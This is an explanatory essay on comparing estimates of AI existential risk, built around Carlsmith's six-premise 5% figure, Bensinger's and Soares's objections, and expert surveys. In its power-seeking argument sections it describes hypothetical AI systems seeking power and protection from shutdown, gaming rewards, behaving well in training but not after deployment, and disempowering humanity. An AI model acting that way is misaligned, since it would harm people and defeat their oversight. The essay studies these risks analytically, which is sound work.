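# How to tell whether a low probability of catastrophe comes from a faulty method or a different judgement

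## The 5% estimate that raised the question, and what can explain a low number

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, either by causing extinction or by leaving the survivors with no way back to a good future. Researchers and company executives regularly estimate the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause one, a number insiders call p(doom). Two careful people can study the same possible catastrophe and reach probabilities that differ a hundredfold. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Axios, 2026) describes p(doom) as a best guess and says there is no scientific way to determine the odds. Other people can, however, examine how each person arrived at their number.

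In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joe Carlsmith put the chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%. He was working at the time for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how seriously to take the risk. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, replied on 30 April 2021 in a comment on the forum post announcing the work, *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* (2021). He wrote that so low a figure "should require some mistake in methodology", and Carlsmith disagreed. Their exchange raises the question of whether a low estimate for any catastrophe comes from a flawed method or from a defensible reading of the evidence.

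### Credence, odds and calibration

A credence is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, from 0 to 1. Someone who would pay at most $5 for a ticket worth $100 if it rains tomorrow has a credence of about 0.05 in rain.

The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation. A credence of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and 5% is odds of 1 to 19. Odds are convenient because you can update them on evidence by multiplying. If a person at 1 to 19 learns something that is twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 2 to 19, or about 9.5%. Odds also show how much evidence a change in credence requires, which percentages hide. Going from 95% to 99.95% takes as much evidence as going from 5% down to 0.05%, because both change the odds by a factor of about 105.

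Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives 5% to each of 200 events is well calibrated if about ten of them happen. If forty happen, the forecaster's "5%" has meant 20% in practice. A single event shows very little, since 5% events do happen one time in twenty, and an existential catastrophe can happen at most once. Testing the calibration of someone who gives 5% to AI catastrophe therefore requires looking at their other forecasts.

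### The six premises

Carlsmith reached his figure by splitting the catastrophe into six premises, giving each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones hold, and multiplying the probabilities. He used "power-seeking" to mean AI systems gaining and keeping power in ways nobody intended, because of problems with their objectives.

| By 2070, assuming the rows above | Credence | Product so far |
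|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks which bring power, that make and carry out plans, and that model what gaining power would achieve | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build such systems | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
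| Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051. The two 40% figures reduce it the most, together by a factor of more than six.

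The 65% on the first premise came from his own forecast of AI progress, which he did not defend in the report. He left a 20% chance that the second was false because collections of specialised systems, none of which plans or has a strategic view of its situation, might do most of the work that people want from AI. He found the third harder to judge. He expected developers to find it very hard to build a system that would never seek power on any input, but they need only build one that does not seek power in the circumstances it meets. He thought it possible that selecting against such behaviour in training would help a lot with that.

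If those three premises hold, somebody is probably building dangerous systems that are tempting to use, so he put the probability of serious damage at 65%. He didn't go higher because smaller failures would give warnings, and companies and governments have strong incentives to avoid trillion-dollar mistakes. He then gave only a 40% chance that the damage would grow into the disempowerment of everyone, because he saw a very large gap between that and a trillion dollars of damage, which is roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas. He admitted giving little thought to the last premise.

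Carlsmith asked readers not to put much weight on the exact numbers. The product of his premises' probabilities ranged from about 0.1% when he gave them low values to about 40% when he gave them high ones. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind that day.

In May 2022 he added a note that raised the total to more than 10%. He later explained in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) that the 5% had bothered him because it implied only about an 8% chance of catastrophe if the relevant systems arrived by 2070, which he had thought 65% likely (0.051 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 0.08). When he imagined facing machines that outstrip people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant.

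In November 2025, Carlsmith announced that he was joining the AI company Anthropic. In the announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), he gave a "double-digit" probability that the technology such companies are building will destroy the entire future of the human species, which could mean anything from 10% to 99%. He gave no deadline and did not tie the estimate to the six premises, so we can't tell from it whether his estimate for 2070 had changed again.

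### Four explanations of a gap

When Carlsmith raised his estimate from 5% to more than 10%, he asked himself whether he had received enough worrying evidence in the interval to justify the change. He answered that he might have, but that he might also just have been wrong. When two people's estimates differ, there are more possible explanations. They may mean different events, have different evidence or differ in judgement, or one of them may have used a faulty method.

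When two estimates look alike, it is easy to overlook that they refer to different events. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave more than 10% to AI killing all humans within the next decade, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Carlsmith's figure of May 2022 was also "more than 10%", but it covered almost fifty years and also counted outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose power. Other things equal, Hubinger's estimate is much more alarming. People with the same outlook also give very different numbers when one of them has a nearer deadline or a narrower catastrophe in mind.

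People's evidence depends on when they make their estimates and whom they talk to. Carlsmith made his first estimate about two years before OpenAI released GPT-4. He also conceded that the friends and colleagues with whom he most discussed AI risk were far more worried about it than a random group would be. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, suspects that selection effects govern which arguments people discover and pass on. If two people's estimates differ because their evidence differs, they can in principle close the gap by telling each other what they know.

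If they have done that and also agreed on the event, any remaining gap must come from how each of them turned the evidence into a number. A methodological error is a flaw in that procedure that someone can demonstrate without first settling whether the catastrophe will happen. If both procedures are sound, the gap is a difference in judgement, which lies in the priors (the probabilities they started from) or in the weight each gives to the evidence.

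A large gap between two estimates may have several causes at once. Suppose one person's estimate is a hundred times the other's, but they are estimating different events, and everyone agrees that the first event is five times as likely as the second. If a mistake in procedure accounts for another factor of four, different judgements explain only the remaining factor of five.

### What counts as an error of method

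The easiest fault to demonstrate is inconsistent probabilities. Carlsmith gives an example with a then hypothetical GPT-6. Someone is 80% confident that the model will be "scary smart", and puts the probability of doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their overall probability of doom should then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%. If they answer 10% when asked directly, at least one of their numbers must change.

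Consistency also limits how much a person can expect to change their mind. Their credence today should equal the average of the credences they might hold later, weighted by probability. Suppose their credence is now *p*, and they see a chance *q* of its rising to *x* times *p*. The average must equal *p*, and those cases alone contribute *q* × *x* × *p* to it, so *q* cannot be more than 1/*x*. For example, a person at 1% should see at most a one-in-ten chance of ever reaching 10%.

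Carlsmith applies this rule to some very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad had offered a figure of one in five million, or 0.00002%. Anyone who holds that estimate must think there is at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. Carlsmith also considers a sceptic who stays below one in a thousand until a journal such as *Nature* publishes the argument for doom. If the sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance of such a paper appearing, and would move above 1% after seeing it, then the sceptic's current estimate should already be above one in a thousand.

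A contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not which number is wrong. Carlsmith's 5% and 65% were consistent with each other but not with the fear he expected to feel, which he had not included in his 2021 calculation. He also thinks that people should not defend an old estimate just to be consistent, and that if it was too low, they should say "oops" and change it.

A procedure is also faulty if it would return a low answer whatever the evidence. Somebody who caps every unprecedented event at 1%, for example, would give the same figure a week before the disaster. One can test for this fault by imagining much worse evidence and checking whether the number would rise. Critics who speak of the multiple-stage fallacy suspect that multiplying the probabilities of many premises has the same defect. Ordinary caution passes the test because, unlike a cap, it can be outweighed by strong evidence.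 Carlsmith, for instance, had a background sense that detailed visions of the future generally turn out wrong, and he tried to allow for it in his numbers.

A critic can also apply the rule behind an estimate to past cases whose outcomes are now known, using only what people knew at the time, and count the results. One miss proves little, because if a rule gives 5% to each of ten independent events, the chance that at least one of them happens is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40%. The chance that three or more happen is only about 1%, so three would count heavily against the rule. Choosing past cases that resemble the disputed one is hard, and a critic who picks only the surprises can make any rule look bad.

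Lastly, an estimate is faulty if it leaves out routes to the catastrophe that its author accepts. The product of the six premises' probabilities covers only the futures in which all six are true, and Carlsmith said that this makes it a lower bound. People might build the dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive, or deploy them by accident. Systems that lack one of the three properties in the first premise might seek power anyway. The 5% that people quote doesn't include the "percentage point or two" that he would have added for all such routes, an adjustment he called especially unprincipled.

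His case is therefore borderline. If he had accepted that the other routes add a further 10% and still reported 5% as the whole risk, he would clearly have made an error. Instead, a critic has to argue that those routes deserve more than one or two percentage points, and that argument is partly about AI, not only about method.

### Differences in priors and weights

Two people can both use sound methods and still reach very different probabilities of catastrophe. Suppose they agree that some evidence is five times as likely if catastrophe is coming as if it is not. If one starts at odds of 1 to 99 and the other at 1 to 4, the first ends at 5 to 99, a little under 5%, and the second at 5 to 4, about 56%. Or suppose both start at 1 to 19 but disagree about the evidence. If one thinks it is twice as likely given catastrophe and the other thinks it is twenty times as likely, they end near 10%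 and 51%. All four calculations are correct, and further evidence would change each result.

A comment under *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a disagreement of this sort among machine-learning researchers. Some doubt that abstract theoretical argument can support strong conclusions when there is little directly relevant data, while others trust it more. Much of the case for AI catastrophe has been abstract argument, so this difference alone can lead to widely different estimates. One camp may well be mistaken, but a critic would have to show this by arguing about the reliability of abstract argument or about AI, because checking the arithmetic wouldn't settle it.

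The line between judgement and error is not always clear. A researcher who distrusts abstract arguments for danger but accepts equally abstract arguments for safety is weighing the same kind of evidence inconsistently. This method favours one answer, and the test with imagined evidence should reveal the bias.

### High estimates, and the order of the checks

High estimates can fail in all of these ways. By the rule about future credences, a person who is 99.99% sure of doom can allow at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%. Carlsmith recalls overhearing a worrier in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern but only *a priori* arguments (those that need no observation) for comfort, so nothing this person observed could lower their estimate. On past cases, Carlsmith suspects that in 1950 he would have predicted more spread and use of nuclear weapons by 2021 than the world has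 seen. A pessimist can also leave out routes to safety that he or she admits in conversation are possible, such as a worldwide ban after a frightening failure.

General suspicion doesn't show that an estimate is wrong, whether the estimate is high or low. Sempere is uneasy about estimates such as 80% by 2070, partly because long chains of reasoning with imperfect concepts add uncertainty, and he thinks something is going wrong when people treat doom as almost certain. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, urges close examination of the assumptions and mathematics behind precise-looking claims of catastrophe. These are reasons to check an estimate, but to show that it is wrong, somebody has to identify the faulty step. The same applies to Bensinger's suspicion of the 5%.

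The order of the checks matters, because some of them make others unnecessary:

1. Make sure that both estimates are about the same event. If they are not, there may be no disagreement to explain.
2. Set out the argument that catastrophe is what happens unless something intervenes, since it affects where each person should start.
3. See whether multiplying premises has pushed the number down.
4. Estimate the same risk in other ways and compare the results.
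5. Find the premises on which the two people differ, and by how much.
6. Compare their records on questions that have resolved.
7. Weigh the claim that only an error could have produced so low a number. It is much easier to judge after a search for actual errors.
8. If the search has found none, decide how far each person should move towards the other.

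## Check that both estimates are about the same event

Public estimates of p(doom) are usually given as bare percentages. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists eleven, from 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy to less than 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun. It gives no deadline for any of them, and it warns that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. Before comparing two such figures, it helps to write each out in full as the probability that a certain outcome happens, from a certain cause, by a certain date, given certain conditions.

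### Outcome, cause and deadline

When one outcome includes another, estimates of the two can sometimes be compared without an exact conversion. Human extinction is one kind of existential catastrophe, so a person's probability of extinction can't be higher than their probability of existential catastrophe from the same causes by the same date. For example, Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for AI killing everyone within a decade implies that he also gives more than 10% to an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070, because a broader outcome and a later deadline can't lower the probability.

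Other outcomes only partly overlap. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and forecasters, asked about AI killing at least 10% of the world's population, according to a Bloomberg article that insider.gr published in Greek. Humanity might recover from such a disaster, and AI systems might permanently disempower everyone while killing far fewer people. The probability of mass death therefore doesn't limit the probability of permanent disempowerment, or vice versa.

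News reports often blur the difference between losing control of AI and human extinction. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The headline is about extinction, but someone could share Christiano's fear and still expect most people to survive.

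Estimates also differ in which causes they count. A reader of Carlsmith's draft asked about a small group using obedient AI systems to disempower everyone else. Carlsmith replied that he worried about this too, but had left misuse out. Another reader pointed out that a narrow definition can lower an estimate by moving some of the risk into another category, and suggested that anyone who estimates the risk of one kind of AI catastrophe should also give a total for all kinds.

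Deadlines can change within a single article. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives a chance of more than 10% that AI could wipe out humanity "this decade", but Hubinger's estimate in the article itself is for "the next decade". The first period ends about four years after he spoke, and the second ends in 2036. If the risk were the same every year, 10% over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030 and about 37% by 2070. But few people expect a constant risk. Someone who thinks the danger will peak soon after a certain kind of system arrives may put nearly all of it before 2036, so you can only convert their number properly by asking how they spread the risk over time.

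In his reply to Bensinger, Carlsmith cited two earlier surveys that both gave 5%. One was of AI researchers and had no target date, and the other, from 2008, was about extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100. He gave the dates, but anyone who repeated only the percentages would make the surveys seem to confirm each other.

### Conditions and other people's opinions

A conditional probability covers only the futures in which its condition holds. For example, Carlsmith's conditional 8% is no more pessimistic than his unconditional 5%, but someone who compares the 8% with another person's unconditional 5% will see a disagreement that may not exist.

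People also differ in whether their estimates take account of what others think. Suppose two people study the arguments about AI separately and both arrive at 50%. One reports 50%. The other gives equal weight to colleagues who say 1% and reports 25.5%, so the two reports differ only because one person defers more to others.

When Bensinger wrote that the world looked to him like one in which the catastrophe happens, a reader asked whether he had adjusted that impression for other people's beliefs. Carlsmith said in 2023 that he had already adjusted somewhat for the many thoughtful people who were less worried than he was. If he then moved his estimate all the way to theirs, he would be counting their opinion twice.

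### Converting the superforecasters' 6%

Superforecasters are people chosen for their excellent records on short-range questions. In 2023 a group of them reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave a 1% chance that all six of his premises would hold by 2070. They also answered separate questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive by 2070. If it does, they gave a 6% chance that out-of-control AGI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200.

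To remove the condition, multiply the two: 0.40 × 0.06 = 0.024, or 2.4%. This is more than twice their 1%, but the two numbers don't contradict each other, because they are still about different events:

- The 2.4% runs to 2200. AGI could arrive in 2060 and cause no catastrophe until 2150. If the group saw one percentage point of risk before 2070 and 1.4 points afterwards, both answers could be right.
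- The systems differ. The group gave 80% to the systems in Carlsmith's first premise arriving by 2070, twice what they gave AGI. A catastrophe from systems that fall short of AGI can count towards the 1% but not towards the 2.4%.
- A catastrophe from out-of-control AGI could come by one of the routes that Carlsmith's six premises leave out.

The 2.4% also leaves out the 60% of futures in which AGI arrives after 2070 or never, so it is not the group's total for 2200. If the group gave a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2200 in those futures, its total would be 0.024 + 0.60 × 0.02, or 3.6%. Multiplying a group's typical answers to two questions also gives only an approximation, since the product may not be anyone's actual estimate.

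The 6% can also make the disagreement look too small, because it is close to Carlsmith's conditional 8%, which, unlike the 6%, covers only the period to 2070. The superforecasters' matching figure is their 1% divided by the 80% they gave his first premise, or about 1.3%. His conditional estimate for the same event was therefore about six times theirs.

### Converting Bensinger's 95%

When the same reader asked Bensinger for an explicit probability, he said he was giving one for a different proposition from Carlsmith's. He defined a "science AGI" as a system that can match top human thinkers in at least two large and mostly unrelated hard sciences, such as particle physics and organic chemistry. He put the probability of an existential catastrophe involving AI above 95% if the first such systems are about as opaque as the best machine-learning systems of 2020 and nothing has already upended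 the world order. He had no unconditional estimate that felt as stable.

To get an unconditional probability, we also need *c*, the probability that his conditions hold, and *r*, the probability of catastrophe if they don't. If we take 95% as his minimum, the unconditional probability is at least 0.95 × *c* + *r* × (1 − *c*).

| Probability that the conditions hold (*c*) | Minimum total if *r* is 0 | Minimum total if *r* is 10% |
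|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.8% | 14.3% |
| 25% | 23.8% | 31.3% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 52.5% |
| 80% | 76.0% | 78.0% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 86.5% |

Someone could accept Bensinger's conditional estimate and still give 5% overall, but only if they put the probability that all his conditions hold at about 5% or less. Bensinger thought the conditions had a high probability, both separately and together, so his overall estimate must be far above 5%.

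His statement has no deadline, while Carlsmith's stops at 2070. To compare them, *c* has to be the probability that the conditions hold early enough for the catastrophe to happen by then. Suppose we borrow Carlsmith's 65% for the arrival of his somewhat different systems, and give an 80% chance that the first ones are opaque and the world is not already transformed. Then *c* is 52%, and the total probability is at least 49% if the catastrophe follows before the deadline. The odds at 95% are 361 times the odds at 5%, while the odds at 49% are about 19 times as high. Most of the apparent gap came from the conditions, but the rest is still very large. Some of what remains may be because Bensinger's wording covers any existential catastrophe involving AI, including deliberate misuse.

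### How wording changes the answers

Small differences in wording can matter even when two groups seem to have answered the same question. In October 2023, for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They gave randomly chosen groups different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

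| Cause and deadline in the question | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no deadline | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI, no deadline | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second version describes a narrower event than the first, because any catastrophe from uncontrollable future AI is also a catastrophe from future AI advances. Its probability should therefore be the same or lower, yet respondents gave it a higher probability on average. No respondent saw more than one version, so none contradicted themselves. But the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

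The 100-year deadline made little difference, either because respondents expected most of the risk within a century or because they paid little attention to the deadline. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the 14.4% as a risk of extinction, although the question also covered severe disempowerment.

In another question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" would exist and divide 100% among its possible long-run effects on humanity. The mean for "extremely bad" effects, with human extinction as the example, was only 9%. Assuming that such machines would exist and describing the outcome more loosely should, if anything, have raised the answer, but having to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes may have lowered it.

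Wording moved the forecasts of AI progress even more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, but when the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues could not explain the 69-year gap. They suggested that respondents might have read "occupations" as including more physical work, or that thinking through particular jobs first had changed their expectations. The answer format also affected the forecasts. The 50% point for all tasks was 17 years away among respondents who gave a year for each of several probabilities, and 34 years away among those who gave a probability for each of several years.

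Grace and colleagues also cite a much more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed nearly a millionfold depending on how researchers asked. Their estimates were much lower when they first saw example odds of rare events. AI researchers may be less suggestible, but a hundredfold gap between two members of the public could come entirely from how they were asked.

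A later round of the survey, which the research group AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026, had similar problems. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% to 10%, and the mean from 16.2% to 18.3%. In 2023, changing the question's wording had moved the median by the same amount. The 50% dates for all tasks and all occupations were still 56 years apart, at 2042 and 2098. Only about 10% of the invited researchers responded, and the survey probably under-represents those at the leading AI companies.

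*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used an adapted version of the general question with people attending an event at Harvard. Before the event, their median answer fell in the 40–60% range, against 5% for the AI researchers in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend, answered at least two years after the researchers, and picked a range instead of writing a number. The adapted question also added a parenthesis containing the word "unimpeded", and anyone who read this as "if nobody intervenes" gave a conditional probability. Because of these differences, the tenfold gap between the medians is weak evidence of how far the two groups disagree about the same event.

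Even surveys in the same series can ask about different things. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that a different team reworded many questions in a 2019 follow-up and changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence, which limits comparison with the other rounds.

### What remains when the definitions match

Matching the definitions removes some disagreements completely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used and when it affects society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

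The review concludes, however, that substantial disagreement remains even when people share definitions and information. Colleagues with similar training who look at the same data often reach very different views on timing and risk. The review doesn't give the size of this remaining disagreement, so readers can't use it to estimate how much of a particular gap would remain. Large language models also drafted most of the text, and one chapter describes the 2023 survey's high-level machine intelligence as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", when Grace and colleagues had asked about a much higher standard, machines that outperform people at every task.

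The review also cites a forecasting tournament in which superforecasters and subject experts still disagreed substantially about AI risk after months of discussion. They were answering the same questions, so mismatched definitions are an unlikely explanation. But they may not have shared all their evidence, since one participant recalled barely any arguing in their group. An adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposite sides work together to find the source of their disagreement, is a better test of whether unshared evidence explains it.

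### A checklist for comparing two estimates

1. Write out the outcome, cause, deadline and conditions for each estimate, using the original question if there was one.
2. See whether one event contains the other. If it does, its probability must be at least as high.
3. Choose one deadline for both, and ask each person how they spread the risk over time.
4. Remove any condition by multiplying by its probability, then add the risk from futures in which it fails.
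5. Ask whether either number already allows for other people's opinions.
6. If the estimates come from surveys, compare the answer formats and the people who responded.
7. Where a conversion needs a guess, try a high and a low value, and treat as real only the part of the gap that survives both.

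## Lay out the argument that catastrophe is the default outcome

Two people who agree on which event they are estimating can still start from opposite expectations. Rob Bensinger expected catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it, so Carlsmith's 5% looked strange to him. Other people expect humanity to carry on much as before, so they think even 5% requires a strong argument. Either side can call its own expectation the default, so it helps to find out what each means by the word.

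### Four meanings of "default"

| Meaning | Question | What would support an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Present trends | What happens if current trends continue, including trends in safety work and regulation? | Data on the trends and reasons to expect them to last |
| No intervention | What happens if nobody does anything more to prevent it? | An account of how the danger develops unopposed |
| Most goals | What would an AI system do if chance picked its goal from all possible goals? | Mathematics, and a rule for counting goals |
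| Presumption | What should people believe, or act on, until somebody proves otherwise? | A reason to put the burden of proof on one side |

A forecast that assumes nobody acts can differ from a forecast based on present trends, even for the same danger. In 1995 many computer programs stored years as two digits, and a lot of them would have failed in 2000 without repairs. But programmers were already working on the problem and more were joining them, so the forecast from present trends was much milder. There was only minor trouble in 2000, which doesn't show that the forecast for a world without repairs was wrong.

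In the thread under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Bensinger said he would naively extrapolate from the present to catastrophe by 2070 "if no exciting surprises happened", but added that he saw a decent chance of such surprises. A reader named Pablo found this uninformative, because someone could agree with it and still greatly lower their estimate after considering what the surprises might be.

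An argument can easily slide from one meaning of "default" to another. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) discusses "prepotent" AI, meaning systems that could transform the world in ways humanity could not stop. It starts from the premise that humans could not survive in most of the possible future states of the Earth, and concludes that deploying a prepotent system without any effort to make it safe would probably bring about one of those states. This conclusion follows only if a system built without safety work would lead to one of the possible states more or less at random. But even careless developers want a product that does what customers ask, which rules out many of those states. The paper partly allows for this by noting that the kind of system we get depends on how much effort people put into safety.

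The proportion of possible goals that would be fatal to humans depends on which goals are counted. Almost all are fatal if the list contains every possible arrangement of the world's atoms that a system might aim for, but few are if it contains the instructions that developers have actually written. Nobody knows which list better resembles the goals that training will produce, so neither proportion can yet be treated as the probability that training will produce a fatal goal.

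The presumption is often about action and not about belief. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, provides an example. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, favours limited rules for now and thinks that much stronger action should depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger. One could accept that policy with a credence of 2% or of 40%, since it also depends on what the rules would cost and whether they would provoke a backlash. (Forecasters also argue about which side has to prove its case.)

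Suppose somebody shows, by some reasonable method of counting, that 90% of possible goals would lead a powerful AI system to disempower humanity. They then give a 90% chance that the systems people actually build will do so if nobody intervenes. Later they drop that condition and report 90% as their p(doom). They have assumed, without arguing for either, that trained goals are like random ones and that nobody will intervene. Low estimates can go wrong in the same way. A sceptic may observe that most bold predictions fail, treat this one as typical without examining it, and give it almost no probability until somebody proves it.

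### The power-seeking argument, step by step

Carlsmith describes the picture behind the argument: intelligent agency is an extremely powerful force, and creating agents much more intelligent than ourselves is "playing with fire". The argument itself can be put in four steps:

1. Developers build highly capable AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals.
2. Power, such as money, computers, influence and protection from being switched off, helps with most goals. Systems of this kind therefore have a reason to seek it.
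3. Training does not reliably produce the goals that developers intended, so some systems don't care about people enough to hold back.
4. People fail to correct or stop these systems before they have taken permanent control.

*Instrumental convergence* is the claim that power and a few other things help with a wide variety of goals, though a few goals, such as doing nothing, are exceptions. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, illustrate it with a system whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems. It could use money to hire research assistants or pay for computers that search for proofs. AI systems could gain power without any one of them being a genius. Software is easy to copy, so a large population of cooperating systems might become powerful through numbers alone, and people might hand over control of useful things such as military drones.

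Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's view that people would build systems with goals because such systems are good at complicated real-world tasks. Developers might give them goals deliberately, or goals might emerge when developers train them on such tasks. Eric Drexler disagrees, arguing that developers can and should make advanced AI without goals of the relevant sort.

Training can go wrong in at least two ways, both of which researchers have seen in small systems. Developers may reward the wrong thing. One system, rewarded for points in a boat-racing game, steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Or the reward may be right, but the system may learn a goal that fits it only in the training environment. Another system, trained to collect virtual apples while avoiding monsters, learned to pick up shields. It kept collecting shields, at the expense of apples,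 where there were no monsters. Neither failure was dangerous, and developers could see both. The worry is that a much more capable system might behave well during training and badly after deployment, when it is harder to stop.

Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks this step is close to certain. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares (2021) likens the hope that alignment (giving AI systems the intended goals) will be easy to the hope that a new program will have no bugs. He also points out that evolution selected humans very strongly for reproduction, yet humans invented condoms. His argument requires only that alignment be too hard to finish in the time between one team building a sufficiently capable system and somebody deploying one, not that it be harder than anything humanity has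 ever done.

Carlsmith replied that evolution tells us little about what happens when intelligent designers are trying to avoid the problem. He also expected developers to learn about the real difficulty from years of work with systems that were already capable enough to reveal it. Paul Christiano has suggested that animal breeding is a better comparison than evolution. He thinks that if people had bred humans for friendliness and obedience, the results would quite likely be friendly and obedient within the present range of human abilities, though the method might fail far beyond it. The two analogies lead to different conclusions because nobody was directing evolution to produce creatures with particular goals, while breeders have never worked with animals cleverer than themselves.

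The fourth step is about people and institutions. Carlsmith had partly relied on "warning shots", failures serious enough to frighten everyone but short of catastrophe. Soares expects few of them because he thinks a system able to do a trillion dollars of damage is already close to being able to kill everybody, so development may pass very quickly from one to the other. He also expects people to fail to act on any warnings they get. Covid-19 was in his terms a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and he bet that governments still wouldn't stop research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

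Carlsmith found the pandemic example fairly compelling, but offered the nuclear industry as a counterexample. Societies reacted very strongly to Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which were far smaller disasters. If a rogue AI system killed 50 million people before somebody got it under control, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb each other's large computing clusters. Soares accepted that such a reaction might be enough, but thought a disaster of that kind was unlikely because so few systems would be able to do that much harm without also being able to do more.

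Without the fourth step, the argument only describes a danger that nobody has dealt with yet. A person could accept the first three steps and still give a low probability of catastrophe because they trust institutions to respond. Soares and Carlsmith looked at the same pandemic and nuclear accidents but expected different things of governments, which looks much more like a difference in judgement than an error of method.

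### The argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book

Soares and MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky put the argument to the general public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its central claim is that if any group anywhere builds artificial superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that engineers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing their parts, that the resulting systems end up with goals nobody chose, and that humanity would lose a conflict with them. They compare their confidence to predicting that an ice cube in hot water will melt, even though nobody can predict where each molecule will go.

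The comparison shows how someone can be unsure of every detail and still sure of the result. We can be that sure about ice because physicists have tested the laws of heat many times. The authors have arguments and small-scale examples for superintelligence, but no comparable record of tests, so the comparison illustrates the kind of claim they are making without supporting it.

MIRI's shorter statement of the case, *The Problem*, warns that research laboratories are building technology "likely to cause human extinction", but says a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The book likewise calls on governments to stop the work. As with Bensinger's 95%, a person can accept the conditional claim and still give a low overall estimate if they expect the course to change. One reason to expect change, raised in a comment on *The Problem*, is that AI systems about as good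 as humans at research and computer security may exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones. People would then develop the superhuman ones in a very different world, with the human-level systems available to help.

### Does survival need everything to go right?

An outcome is *conjunctive* if it needs every one of several things to happen, and *disjunctive* if any one of them would be enough. Carlsmith's six premises treat catastrophe as conjunctive. Survival is then disjunctive, since it follows if any of the premises fails (leaving aside routes that the premises don't cover). Soares thinks this is the wrong way round. He offers an argument in which humanity survives to 2070 only if it gets all three of the following:

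- at least 20 years to prepare
- an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy
- a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently

Someone trying to be moderate might give these 50%, 75% and 60%. The chance of survival is then 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.60 = 22.5%, and the chance of catastrophe is 77.5%. Soares chose the numbers only to show what such an argument feels like. His point was that someone who reaches 5% by listing what catastrophe requires should also list what survival requires, then reconcile the two answers. The chances of survival and catastrophe by the same date must add up to 100%. Here, 5% for catastrophe and 22.5% for survival add up to only 27.5%, so at least one of the lists must be wrong.

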